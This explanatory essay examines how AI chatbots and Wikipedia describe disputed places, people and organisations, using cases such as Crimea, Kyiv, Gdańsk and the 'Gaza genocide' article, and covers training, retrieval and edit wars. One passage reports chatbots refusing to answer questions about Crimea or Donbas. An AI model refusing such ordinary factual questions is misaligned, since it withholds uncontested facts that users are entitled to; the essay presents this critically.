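# Who decides how AI systems describe disputed people, places and organisations

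## What makes a subject contested, and where a model's account of it comes from

A contested entity is a person, place or organisation that parties with a stake in it describe in incompatible ways. Makers of reference works have always had to choose how to present such subjects. An atlas publisher has to draw some line between Russia and Ukraine, and an encyclopedia editor has to pick some noun to follow "Hamas is a". The same choice now arises when people ask about these subjects in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models. A language model generates text one small piece at a time, following patterns it learned from an enormous body of writing. When someone asks who owns a disputed peninsula, the model usually produces a sentence or two, and many people and institutions have influenced what that answer says.

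### Five kinds of dispute

The parties to a dispute may be fighting over quite different things:

1. A name. In November 2025 news outlets published a leaked American peace plan for Ukraine. The text in Axios' *Trump's full 28-point Ukraine-Russia peace plan* (2025) has "Luhansk", which follows the Ukrainian spelling. TRT World's *Ukraine to cede Donbass region to Russia, cap troops at 600,000* quotes the same clause with "Lugansk", which follows the Russian. Nobody doubts which place the writers mean.

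2. Legal status. Taiwan has its own government and army, and the argument is over whose territory it is in law. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, who built a dataset of 251 disputed territories called BorderLines for *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), list two claimants: the Republic of China and the People's Republic of China.

3. A boundary. In November 2026 Vladimir Putin told American envoys that he would accept only Russia's "state border" as a dividing line. As Averre (2026), in *Putin’s Ukraine peace plan*, points out, Moscow draws that border around four whole Ukrainian regions, including land its army has never taken.

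4. A classification. Russian courts banned the Mejlis, a representative body of the Crimean Tatars, as an extremist organisation in 2016. Ukraine recognises it as the Tatars' legitimate voice.

5. A person's character or record. In Russia's account at the United Nations in 2014, Viktor Yanukovych was a president who had agreed to a compromise with his opponents and then had to leave Ukraine. A Kyiv court convicted him of high treason in 2019.

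One word can carry several of these at once. Russia's representative told the General Assembly that Crimea had "reunified" with his country, while the European Union's representative called it an "illegal annexation". Anyone who adopts either term also takes a position on Crimea's legal status.

### Disputes and plain errors

If a chatbot said that the UN General Assembly voted down its resolution *Territorial integrity of Ukraine* (2014), it would be making a mistake that anyone could check. The voting record shows 100 states in favour, 11 against, 58 abstaining and 24 not voting. "Crimea belongs to Russia" is a different sort of statement, because the Ukrainian and Russian governments could agree on every date and troop movement and still disagree about it.

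The awkward cases arise when an interested party denies something that the evidence establishes. Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians in Bucha, near Kyiv, in 2022, and the Kremlin maintains that the massacre was staged. If disagreement alone made a question open, any government could open one by denying the facts. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposite faults that editors should avoid: stating an opinion as fact, and stating a fact as opinion ("Scientists believe that the Earth is round"). A chatbot that presented the staging story as one of two respectable views would be stating a fact as opinion. The research group Policy Genome treated the story as false when it tested six chatbots on Russian narratives about the war (Euronews, 2026).

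Whoever decides which questions are open may have a stake in them. The government-sponsored Estonian Language Institute ranks models on how well they avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its strategic narratives. According to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda*, the institute and a volunteer defence group chose 14 categories of topics, which cover Crimea's current status. The institute may well be right about Crimea, but a model's score there depends partly on which claims the Estonians classed as disputed and which as false, and a Russian institute would class them differently.

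### Control and sovereignty

Much of the confusion about disputed territory comes from conflating de facto control with de jure sovereignty. De facto control means actually running a place, with one's own police, courts and border officers. De jure sovereignty means holding legal title to it. In most of the world the same state has both, so a phrase like "belongs to" covers both. In Crimea the two diverged in 2014, when Russian forces took the peninsula and Russia declared it part of its territory after a referendum that Ukraine and most Western states reject.

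Miklasová (2024), in *Ukraine v. Russia (re Crimea)*, describes how the European Court of Human Rights tried to separate control of Crimea from sovereignty over it in a judgment of June 2024. The Court held that Russia had exercised "effective control" since 27 February 2014, based on the presence of its troops without Ukraine's consent. It then placed the peninsula's status under international law "outside the scope of the case". Miklasová doubts that the separation held, because the Court went on to apply the law of occupation, and an occupier by definition has not acquired sovereignty. A writer who calls Crimea "occupied" is therefore making a claim about sovereignty as well as control.

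Diplomats negotiate over the difference between de jure and de facto recognition. An American draft from April 2025, which the Ukrainian outlet NV published in *Trump's 'ceasefire plan' revealed in full*, offered Russia de jure recognition in Crimea but only de facto recognition in Luhansk. By November, a draft that Axios obtained described Crimea as only "de facto Russian". Neither draft became a settlement. In October 2026 Putin was still calling the land in question "the territory of historical Russia", and a source close to the Ukrainian president's office still insisted that "Ukraine does not give up its territories", according to Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026).

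### Four answers about Crimea

The question "Which country does Crimea belong to?" is worded like a question about the capital of France. Here are four replies a chatbot might give.

The sentence "Crimea belongs to Ukraine" is a claim about legal title, and it is Ukraine's position. Britain shares that position. Its ambassador Archie Young told a UN committee in November 2026 that "Crimea is Ukraine", according to Newsroom America's *'Crimea is Ukraine'* (2026). Young also named Russia as the occupying power. The first sentence omits the occupation, so a reader who knew nothing else would expect to find Ukrainian police in Crimea.

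Russia's representative, Vitaly Churkin, defended the annexation of Crimea in 2014 by arguing that Crimeans had made a voluntary choice and that the peninsula's transfer to Soviet Ukraine in 1954 had been arbitrary. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Calling upon States Not to Recognize Changes* (2014) includes both arguments, along with the Assembly's finding that the referendum was invalid. If an AI system answers only "Crimea belongs to Russia", it leaves all of this out, and the reader can't tell whether "belongs" describes who controls the peninsula or endorses the annexation.

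"Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014 and governs it as part of Russia. Ukraine claims it, and the UN General Assembly has affirmed Ukraine's sovereignty within its internationally recognised borders." This version gives control and legal recognition a sentence each. It is the most useful of the four for somebody who simply wants to know the situation, since they could work out whose border guards they would meet and what a British consulate would tell them. It omits that the resolution was non-binding and that the 100 states that voted for it were just over half of the UN's 193 members (though abstaining is far from endorsing Russia's claim). Some readers may also take the pairing to mean that force and law give equally strong claims to the territory, which Kyiv would reject.

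An AI system that responds to a question about Crimea with "I can't discuss political topics" leaves out even the facts that nobody contests, such as the vote count. Readers can't tell whether the facts are unknown or the company is nervous. In 2024 Valery Fadeyev, head of Russia's presidential human rights council, complained that the Russian voice assistants Alisa and Marusya would not answer "Who does Donbas belong to?". He noted with some surprise that ChatGPT gave one side's opinion and then the other's (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants*, 2024). Igor Ashmanov, another member of the council, objected to that kind of balance, at least for children, saying that "the child should have one answer" (The Moscow Times, 2024).

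Real chatbots switch between these. *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023) records ChatGPT's replies to three questions about Crimea. One reply called the peninsula "part of Ukraine, although it is currently controlled by Russia", another called its sovereignty "a matter of international dispute", and the third said without qualification that international law gave sovereignty to Ukraine. Some tests cannot detect these differences. The BorderLines questions are multiple choice, with one option per claimant, so a model cannot distinguish control from recognition in its answer.

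### From source to answer

A model's account of a contested subject starts with what people publish, such as government statements, news reports, court judgments and scholarship. A publisher can slant an account without printing anything false. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, observe that Russian media stress de facto control of territory in the war, while Ukrainian media stress de jure control. Each can be accurate about the kind of control it stresses. Whoever publishes a great deal, free of charge and in many languages, has the most influence at this stage.

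Encyclopedia editors then condense the sources. Wikipedia's volunteers work in more than 300 separate language editions, under a neutrality rule that requires them to describe a controversy without trying to resolve it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, stays out of day-to-day editing. Databases condense information further, typically into entries that link a subject, a property and a value. An entry might link "Ceuta" to "Spain" through the property "belongs to". Morocco also claims Ceuta, but the entry leaves that out unless an editor adds it.

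Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a model. The developer gathers text and has the model repeatedly predict the next word fragment, adjusting its internal numbers each time so that the correct continuation becomes more likely. One openly available English collection, FineWeb, runs to more than 15 trillion fragments. The finished model has learned tendencies from the text and has no stored documents to consult, and phrasings that were common in the text tend to come out more readily. Developers control this stage by choosing and filtering the text. Publishers also influence it, because they can block the programs that collect web pages. Li and colleagues attribute a steep drop in pages from editorially independent public broadcasters, starting in late 2024, to such blocking. Pages from state-controlled outlets fell far less, so those outlets' share of the two groups' combined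 pages grew.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text but answers questions poorly. In post-training, the developer trains it on example questions with good replies, and often on pairs of replies in which people, or another model, have marked the better one. *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes Russian models released at each stage, as a base model, an instruction-trained version and a version trained on preferences. Whoever writes the guidelines for marking replies can decide whether an unqualified answer about Crimea ranks above one that gives competing claims. In the 2023 BorderLines tests, Li and colleagues found that instruction-trained models matched the reference database on who owns a territory less often than the base models did. Those were early models, and the result may not hold for current ones, but it suggests that post-training can change the substance of a model's answers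 as well as their tone.

The developer can also attach standing instructions, a text placed ahead of every conversation and usually hidden from the user. A company that builds its own product on someone else's model can add some too. An instruction might require the model to state both claims whenever a user asks about disputed land. This is the cheapest way to change the model's answers, because it only takes editing a paragraph, while retraining a model is slow and expensive. In a similar test, Li and colleagues had models answer as a nationalist or a UN peacekeeper, and the answers changed with the role.

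Last, many chatbots use retrieval: software searches an index of documents for passages that match the question and gives the highest-ranked few to the model, which answers from those passages and its training. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, built such a system with ten Wikipedia paragraphs per question. They scored each model on how much the country it named as a territory's owner depended on the language of the question. GPT-4o-mini's score averaged 23.6 across the disputed territories without documents, and 0.9 with passages drawn from several languages. But models sometimes used the same documents selectively, favouring the answer they already leaned towards, and only about a fifth of the retrieved passages directly discussed a territory's status.

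At this stage, influence lies with whoever runs the search index, the developer who decides which sites to exclude, and anyone who can get a page to rank highly. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue put 300 prompts about the war to four major chatbots, and 18% of the replies cited Russian state-linked sources, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. Citing a source puts it in front of the reader, even if the reply cites it only to rebut it.

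### What a single answer hides

A reader who distrusts a sentence in Wikipedia's article on Crimea can follow its footnote, read the editors' arguments over the wording on the discussion page, and check earlier versions to see who changed what. A chatbot's reply comes with much less information about its origins. Any links beneath it lead to pages the software retrieved, but they don't show which texts shaped the model in pretraining or which replies the markers preferred. The reply is also only one of several the model could have given, since generation usually involves some chance. For this reason, Li and colleagues ran each of their retrieval settings ten times and averaged the results. A user sees the result of one run, written as fluently as an answer about the boiling point of water.

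On 21 July 2026 Russia Matters, a Harvard-based site on Russian affairs, put the same nine questions to five chatbots from five countries in less than two hours. Four gave 2022 as the year the Russia-Ukraine war began, while Ukraine's Lapathoniia gave 2014, the start date Kyiv uses. The disagreement became visible only when the answers were compared, and hardly anyone asking a chatbot for a date will compare five of them.

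## How Wikipedia's neutrality policy handles a dispute

Wikipedia's editors also have to give a start date for the Russia-Ukraine war, but they argue about it in public and under a written policy. That policy, neutral point of view (NPOV), requires every article to represent fairly and in proportion the significant views that reliable sources have published on its subject. Wikipedia considers a source reliable if it has a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy. Editors of English Wikipedia can't agree to ignore the policy for a particular article. Johnson and colleagues found a matching policy page in 126 of the more than 300 language editions, and editors interpret it somewhat differently from one edition to another.

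### From sources to wording

An editor who follows the policy first finds out what reliable sources have published about the subject. She gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in those sources, which Wikipedians call due weight. She attributes opinions to whoever holds them and states undisputed facts plainly. Then she checks her wording, preferring "the minister said" to "the minister claimed" because "claimed" can hint that the minister was lying.

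Johnson and colleagues divide the policy into two parts, tone and due weight, and an article can satisfy one while failing the other. For example, an article about a mining company could be calm and well footnoted but spend nine paragraphs on a minor lawsuit and one on everything else the company has done. Weight is harder to judge than tone, since a reader can spot a loaded adjective without knowing the subject but has to know the literature to notice that half of it is missing from the article. Language models struggle with the policy too. In *Seeing Like an AI*, a paper reviewed in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, they identified biased edits with 64% accuracy on a test where guessing would score 50%.

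Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors describe a controversy without settling it. One reason is that most editors are volunteers whom readers have never heard of, so readers have no reason to accept their verdict on Crimea, but anyone can check whether a cited book contains the view that an article attributes to it. Another is that editors who disagree about who owns the peninsula can still agree on who claims it and on what grounds, so they can write the article together.

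If some sources put the dead in a massacre at 100 and others at 1,000, a Wikipedia editor should report both figures and who gives them. Averaging them to 550 would produce a number that nobody had published. The two sides also don't automatically get equal space. As a warning, the policy gives the example of a sentence that sets Simon Wiesenthal's account of the Holocaust against David Irving's denial of it. Citing one man for each view wrongly suggests that historians are evenly split.

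### Biased sources and rival names

Wikipedia editors may use biased sources, which present a particular viewpoint, as distinct from unreliable sources, which misrepresent facts. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a government's statements, which may contain only the official line but are very good evidence of what that line is. By that reasoning, the Russian foreign ministry is a good source for "Russia regards Crimea as its territory" but a poor one for "Crimea is Russian territory".

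Reliability depends on what an editor wants to use the source for. Editors argue about individual cases on a public noticeboard, and they summarise the outcomes for frequently discussed outlets in a colour-coded table called the Perennial Sources list. The list isn't binding, but according to Johnson and colleagues, once editors have judged a source unreliable, the median time it stays in articles falls to a third.

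In June 2024 English Wikipedia's editors classed the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, as a generally unreliable source on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Roughly speaking, they still accepted it as a source on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism are not involved. The administrator who assessed the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL had published misinformation about the conflict and never retracted it. The ADL's pro-Israel stance alone would not have been enough to class it as unreliable. The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it.

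Titles pose a separate problem, because an article can contain several views but has only one title. Editors generally pick the name that reliable English-language sources use most, even if some readers consider it biased, and give the alternatives in the text. They avoid double titles such as "Derry/Londonderry". On English Wikipedia, the city is Derry and the county around it is County Londonderry. Titles therefore change after publishers change the names they use. Ukraine made "Kyiv" the official English spelling of its capital in 1995, but editors kept the article at "Kiev" until September 2020, and moved it only after the Associated Press, the BBC and others had switched.

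When a subject has no established name, editors write a descriptive title, which must not suggest a view for or against the subject. Editors may use an established name even if it does suggest such a view. The outcome of a dispute over a title can therefore depend on whether a phrase is already an established name.

### Ten sources on one organisation

Suppose ten reliable sources discuss an armed organisation, the invented Northern Front. Seven call it a militant group, two a terrorist organisation and one a liberation movement. An editor might open the article with "The Northern Front is a militant group. The government of its home country and the security scholar A. Brandt class it as a terrorist organisation." The editor might then give the liberation view a sentence further down, attributed to the historian who holds it.

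The policy bars editors from opening with "The Northern Front is a liberation movement", deleting the terrorist classification, or giving the three descriptions a paragraph each as though they had equal support. It leaves much else to editors' judgment, including how to count the sources. If four of the seven are newspapers that reprinted the same agency report, the split is closer to four, two and one. If one of the two is the standard academic history of the conflict, an editor could reasonably argue that it outweighs several newspapers.

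The labels may not conflict, since a group can be both militant and terrorist. If the seven rejected the word "terrorist", the article has a disagreement to report. But if they just didn't use it, the two may only be adding detail.

Editors must also decide whether to state as fact that an organisation is a "militant group". They should treat a seriously contested assertion as an opinion and an uncontested one as a fact, but the policy sets no percentage that separates the two. In 2003, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales proposed a test for minority views. If a significant minority holds a view, it should be easy to name prominent adherents, and if an extremely small minority holds it, it doesn't belong in the article. A view held by only one eminent historian could pass or fail this test, depending on who applies it.

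The result also depends on how the ten outlets were chosen. Suppose editors had earlier classed five other outlets as unreliable, and all five call the Front a liberation movement. Including them would make the split seven, two and six, and the article would have to present the disagreement from its first line.

### Measured slant

Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu of Harvard Business School ran the best-known test of Wikipedia's neutrality. For a 2012 study, they took 28,382 articles on American politics as they stood in January 2011 and scored each by whether it used more phrases typical of Democrats or of Republicans in Congress. Democrats were more likely to use phrases such as "civil rights" and "trade deficit", and Republicans phrases such as "illegal immigration" and "border security". Older articles mostly leaned Democratic, and newer ones were closer to neutral. Individual articles changed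 little as people revised them. The average became more neutral mainly because editors added new articles with different leanings, so someone who reads only one article may still get a slanted account.

In 2014 Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared about 4,000 Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in *Encyclopædia Britannica*. Wikipedia articles with fewer revisions leaned more Democratic than Britannica's, especially on civil rights, corporations and government, although entries on immigration tended to lean Republican. This suggests that heavy revision somewhat reduces political slant.

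The method mostly tests word choice, and it treats the midpoint between Democrats and Republicans as neutral. NPOV instead defines neutrality by the reliable sources on each subject, which may not sit at that midpoint. David Rozado's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), published by the conservative Manhattan Institute, has a similar problem. It found that articles associate more negative sentiment with right-wing public figures than with left-wing ones. Under NPOV an article should be about as critical as its sources, so the slant could have come from the editors or from the press they cited.

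Research on who edits an article is more encouraging. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Feng Shi and colleagues estimated the political leanings of American editors and compared the mix behind each article with its quality rating. Politically polarised groups generally produced higher-rated articles than like-minded groups or moderates did, on social issues and science as well as politics. They disagreed often, which led to more focused debate. However, the ratings come from Wikipedians themselves, and the editors chose which articles to work on, so people willing to put up with opponents may simply write better articles. The finding still fits Greenstein and Zhu's second study. It also suggests that NPOV works worst on obscure subjects, where the only people watching may be two or three like-minded editors.

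To test how Wikipedia's editors weight facts, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow added positive and negative facts, all from reliable sources, to the biographies of US senators. They reported in 2015 that other editors removed the negative facts more often and faster. The gap did not appear for senators who had recently retired or died, which suggests that somebody was protecting politicians still in office.

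Newer research looks at which sources editors choose. In *Polarization and Reliability of News Sources in Wikipedia* (2024), Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza analysed the news outlets among nearly 30 million citations on English Wikipedia. They found a moderate but systematic lean towards outlets with liberal audiences. The lean remained when they accounted for the outlets' factual reliability, which suggests that accuracy alone doesn't explain which outlets editors cite.

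### The "Gaza genocide" article

A Wikipedia editor created an article in December 2023 under the title "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". In July 2024, after two months of debate, editors renamed it "Gaza genocide", which made the disputed classification the name of the subject. By late 2025, its first sentence described as fact Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza.

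On 2 November 2025 Jimmy Wales wrote on the article's discussion page that the claim of genocide was "highly contested" and that the article therefore lacked a neutral point of view, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025). He wanted the opening to say that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected" the characterisation of Israel's actions as genocide, according to NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite ‘Gaza genocide’ entry* (2025). He said he was speaking for himself, not for the Wikimedia Foundation. An administrator had locked the page five days before Wales's comment because of disputes among editors, though some outlets reported that Wales had locked it.

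A draft article in The Signpost, which Wales called potentially misleading about his views, records the replies. One editor, Bluethricecreamman, answered that the wording came from dozens of hours of discussion and represented the current consensus. Another, Hemiauchenia, asked why the encyclopedia should give UN and human rights scholars the same weight as governments and commentators who were obviously partisan. Wales replied, "Because that's what neutrality demands," explaining that major governments, analysts and NGOs were debating the issue.

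Wales and his critics disagreed mainly about whose views can make a claim contested. Wales included governments. His critics gave most weight to UN investigators, human rights groups and genocide scholars, and treated governments as interested parties. If governments count, the classification is plainly disputed, because Israel and some other states reject it. Specialists are closer to agreement, though some academics dissent. Editors can find support in the policy for either approach, because it forbids stating contested claims as fact and also warns against giving a minority view too much weight.

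Both openings also have a weakness under the policy. Wales's version leaves out which bodies are on each side and how many there are, although editors are supposed to indicate the relative prominence of opposing views. The existing version does not distinguish a scholarly judgment from a legal one. The International Court of Justice ordered interim measures in South Africa's case against Israel in January 2024, but has not yet given a final judgment on whether Israel committed genocide.

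Editors did not make the change Wales wanted. In December 2025 the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR, 2025) and 42 other organisations published a letter accusing him and his co-founder Larry Sanger of attempted censorship and genocide denial, and urging editors to reject their interventions. In November 2026 the article's first sentence was identical to the version from a year earlier. Editors had made the opening paragraph slightly more precise, and it now says that various bodies have recognised the genocide "in either a legal or scholarly sense". Further down, the introduction includes Israel's denial and mentions that some academics and countries challenge the classification.

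Outside groups are still fighting over who controls Wikipedia's coverage of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. ADL's *Damage Done* (2026) complains that nobody has reviewed the work of editors whom Wikipedia banned for misconduct, and counts 19 active accounts that shape coverage of Israel, Hamas and the October 7 attacks, according to Israel National News (2026). Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), published a month later, describes twenty years of attacks from the pro-Israel side. Neither group is impartial. Editors had already ruled against using the ADL as a source, and Jewish Insider reported in 2024 that people in Tech for Palestine had coordinated edits to articles on the conflict.

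### Who judges reliability

Larry Sanger, who helped found Wikipedia in 2001 and left the following year, thinks the policy itself produces this kind of result. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he objects that neutrality now depends on first deciding which sources are reliable and which views are significant. People with different worldviews disagree about that, and whoever decides it has settled the dispute before the weighing begins, as with the five excluded outlets in the Northern Front example. Sanger describes the favoured outlook as "globalist, academic, secular, and progressive". One of his examples is the article "Yahweh", which introduces its subject as an ancient Semitic deity of weather and war. He complains that it ignores serious religious scholars who read the Bible differently.

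Larry Sanger wants to return to his January 2002 wording of the policy, which required editors to represent all sides of a dispute fairly and not even insinuate that one of them was correct. He is right that practice has changed. In a 2023 article in the *American Political Science Review*, Sverrir Steinsson traced how editors reinterpreted the policy while those friendlier to fringe theories left. As a result, Wikipedia took firmer stances on contested issues, a change Steinsson credits with improving the site's perceived reliability.

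The main reply to Sanger is that somebody has to decide which views to include. He concedes this himself, writing that Wikipedia can't represent every view because there are many cranks in the world. He would include many more views, though, and he objects to picking winners without regard to how common a view is in the general population. But it is unclear which population editors should consult about Crimea. If popularity counted, the story that the Bucha massacre was staged would gain weight wherever state television had persuaded enough viewers. A reliability test at least gives editors something to check, such as an outlet's record of corrections, and they check it in public, where anyone can object.

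The reply addresses only part of the objection. Heather Ford, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney who has studied Wikipedia for more than 15 years, pointed out in an article for The Conversation that people can dispute both what makes a source reliable and what counts as consensus among sources. She concludes that neutrality takes continuing work, not that all accounts are equally good, and notes that articles can become less neutral when organised groups target them. A verdict on a source also applies beyond the dispute that prompted it, so if editors misjudge one newspaper, the error can affect every article that might have cited it.

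Sanger tried and failed to change Wikipedia's rules from inside. In June 2026 he proposed a group called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity. While editors debated it, he shared a link to the discussion with his 91,000 followers on X. Editors banned him indefinitely for canvassing, which means recruiting outsiders to sway a decision (404 Media, *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*). Sanger denies canvassing and called the process a "kangaroo court".

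The Wikimedia Foundation may now play a larger part in defining neutrality. In March 2025 it announced a working group of editors, trustees, researchers and advisers to explore common neutral point of view (NPOV) standards for all language editions, and by June 2026 Wikipedians were commenting on a proposed global standard. Wales has said he leads an NPOV working group and that "Zionism" is among the articles it has studied. *WMF to explore "common standards" for NPOV policies* (JPxG, Oltrepier and HaeB, 2025) noted that nobody yet knew how much independence the language editions would keep.

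## What edit wars show about how disputes end

Wikipedia's editors would disagree about how to apply even a shared neutrality standard. The quickest way for an editor to respond to a change they dislike is to undo it, which takes a click or two because Wikipedia keeps every version of every article. Editors call this a revert, and a long exchange of reverts is an edit war. Wikipedia prohibits edit wars, and under its three-revert rule an editor who reverts the same page more than three times in 24 hours can expect a block. Edit wars still happen, and because the site logs every revert, researchers can study how they end.

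### Measuring an edit war

To find reverts automatically, researchers compute a short code, called a hash, from the text of each version of an article. Two versions with the same hash are identical, so whoever saved the later one undid everything in between. But a simple count of reverts doesn't identify disputes, because many reverts just remove vandalism. Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues (2011), in *Edit wars in Wikipedia*, found about 1,750 reverts in the history of the article on Benjamin Franklin, whom hardly anyone was arguing about, and only about 660 in that of Gdańsk, a city whose name editors had fought over for years.

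Sumi and colleagues therefore count only mutual reverts, where each of two editors has reverted the other at least once. They weight each pair by the smaller of the two editors' edit counts on that article. They add up the weights, leaving out the heaviest pair so that a feud between two people doesn't pass for a war, and multiply by the number of editors involved in mutual reverts:

M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

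E is that number of editors, Nᵈ is the number of edits the reverted editor has made to the article, and Nʳ is the number the reverting editor has made to it.

Suppose Ana has made 400 edits to an article about a disputed island, Boris 300, Chen 200 and Dora 100. Ana and Boris have reverted each other, as have Ana and Chen, and Boris and Dora. Each pair's weight is the smaller of its two edit counts, so the weights are 300, 200 and 100. Without the heaviest pair, the weights add up to 300, and multiplying that by the number of editors, four, gives a score of 1,200.

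Suppose an editor with 400 edits to an article about pumpkins has exchanged reverts with four vandals, who made 4, 3, 2 and 1 edits before administrators blocked them. Without the heaviest pair, the sum is 6, and multiplying it by the five editors gives a score of 30. That is one-fortieth of the island article's score, even though the pumpkin article has more editors and more pairs. Vandals rarely last long enough to make many edits, so their pairs add almost nothing to the score. A vandal who never returns to revert the person who cleaned up doesn't form a pair.

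Sumi and colleagues checked the measure by judging random samples of 30 articles at different scores. They considered 27% controversial at a score of 50, 60% at 1,000 and 97% at 5,600. They set the threshold at 1,000 and estimated that fewer than 1% of English Wikipedia's three million articles were seriously disputed. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014) reports that an independent comparison also found the measure among the most reliable. But because the measure depends on exact restorations, it misses editors who fight by rewording each other's sentences. It also can't show whether the surviving version was any good.

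### How the fights end

Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, tracked the score over the lifetime of English articles up to January 2010. The score almost never falls, so a flat stretch means peace. They found three patterns:

- Consensus. The score climbs slowly, then steeply, and levels off once editors settle.
- Temporary consensus. War and peace alternate, because of news events or because new editors arrive who dislike the settlement. In 44 articles about well-established facts, chosen to exclude the effect of news, a new war began about every 1,300 edits.
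- Never-ending war. The score keeps rising and editors never settle, even briefly.

About 12,000 of the 3.2 million articles scored above 1,000, and most of these had either reached a lasting consensus or never reached one. Fewer than 100 articles scored above a million, and all of them were never-ending edit wars.

A few editors did much of the fighting. In many articles, five pairs of editors accounted for more than half of the score. Their share was lower in the never-ending wars, because new editors kept replacing those who left.

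Yasseri and colleagues also read the discussion pages and concluded that debates rarely ended on their merits. They usually ended because somebody intervened from outside, people gave up from exhaustion, or one group clearly outnumbered the other. The researchers formed this impression from reading and did not count cases, and Wikipedia has added many rules since 2010, but their conclusion is still a useful reason to doubt that the better argument wins.

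*The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues, 2013), a book chapter that appeared in 2014, ranked the most disputed articles in ten language editions. Its formula uses the total number of editors, which doesn't match the definition in the earlier papers. George W. Bush topped the English list, Croatia the German, Chile the Spanish and a football club from Craiova the Romanian. Across the ten top-100 lists, 25% of the articles were about politics, 17% about places and 15% about religion.

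Editors in different languages mostly fought over different articles. Only "Jesus" and "Homeopathy" made the top 100 in English, German, French and Spanish, and 67 of the English 100 appeared on none of the other three lists. When the researchers combined the ten editions into three groups, just seven articles appeared in all three groups, including "Israel", "Adolf Hitler" and "The Holocaust". An article that editors have fought over for years in one language may therefore have had little scrutiny in another.

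### Gdańsk or Danzig

The Polish port of Gdańsk was for centuries a largely German-speaking city, known in English as Danzig. Editors of English Wikipedia began arguing about its name in 2001, the year the article appeared. Dariusz Jemielniak, who wrote a book on Wikipedia's editors, counted almost 1,400 changes to the article between January 2003 and February 2005, according to Hi-story Lessons, an educational website. He identified four camps. German nationalists argued that the city had long been German, and Polish nationalists argued that, apart from some interruptions, it had always been Polish. Pragmatists wanted the name that sources used most. The fourth camp wanted a compromise and tried to remove the most provocative edits.

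The pragmatists had the most promising argument, but English-language books generally call the city Danzig when discussing the eighteenth century and Gdańsk when discussing the present. So editors divided the city's history into six periods and held a two-week vote on each, which ended in March 2005. About 100 people took part, according to The Signpost's *Gdansk or Danzig* (2005). They strongly favoured Gdańsk before 1308 and after 1945, and Danzig from 1308 to 1466 and from 1793 to 1945. Danzig barely won for 1466 to 1793, when the city was culturally German but under Polish overlordship. The Signpost reported that participants had pointed out during the vote that English-language sources generally used that name for the period.

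Voters also agreed that an article should give both names at first mention, and that a biography should use the German place name for a clearly German person and the Polish one for a clearly Polish person. Most importantly, they exempted editors who enforced the outcome from the three-revert rule, so anyone who kept changing Gdańsk to Danzig in references to the modern city would run out of reverts before the editors who changed it back.

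Some people used newly created accounts to take part in the vote, but its rules have lasted, and a notice on the discussion pages of affected articles still lists them. Editors moved on to smaller arguments. In 2019, one objected to "Gdańsk is a Polish city" and preferred "a city in Poland".

### Kiev or Kyiv

"Kyiv" comes from the Ukrainian name of Ukraine's capital and "Kiev" from the Russian one. Supporters of changing the spelling on English Wikipedia to "Kyiv" argued that it was official and that "Kiev" treated Ukraine as part of Russia's sphere. Opponents replied that an English encyclopedia should use the most common English spelling, as it does with Warsaw. The first twelve attempts to change the spelling failed. By the thirteenth, in September 2020, the argument had filled fifteen archived discussion pages and many users had been blocked, according to the Ukrainian Wikipedia's press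 office, quoted by UNIAN.

Events outside Wikipedia led it to change "Kiev" to "Kyiv". Ukraine's foreign ministry had launched a campaign called KyivNotKiev in 2018 to persuade the world to switch. The US federal government, dozens of airports and the news outlets did so (AIN.UA, 2020), and English Wikipedia followed. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said in Ukrainform's *Wikipedia starts using 'Kyiv' instead of 'Kiev'* that telling Wikipedians "Kiev" was wrong had not worked, because they used the spelling more common in authoritative sources.

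Ukraine thus won the argument by changing the sources, which broke no Wikipedia rule. Someone interviewed for a 2022 report by two British think tanks alleged that paid editors had tried to block the renaming, but any such effort only delayed it.

The new title held, and soon other people were citing it as evidence. In November 2020 somebody asked the maintainers of the time zone database, which computers use to work out local time, to adopt "Kyiv". Paeps (2020), a contributor who usually opposed renaming, was open to it. He wrote that English Wikipedia had already researched which spelling was dominant, and he was "happy to take their word for it". Wikipedia had followed the newspapers, but later counts of sources that use "Kyiv" will include some that adopted it on Wikipedia's authority.

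### Who is allowed to edit

Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can force an edit war to end by protecting the page, so that only experienced editors, or only administrators, can change it. This stops the reverts, but it also freezes whichever version was on the page at that moment.

In June 2024 editors fought over two rival articles about an Israeli raid on the Nuseirat refugee camp in Gaza. One described a rescue operation, based on Israel's official account, and the other a massacre, based on figures from the Gaza Health Ministry. Administrators restricted editing on both. After months of discussion, editors merged the articles as "Nuseirat rescue and massacre", keeping both sides' terms in the title.

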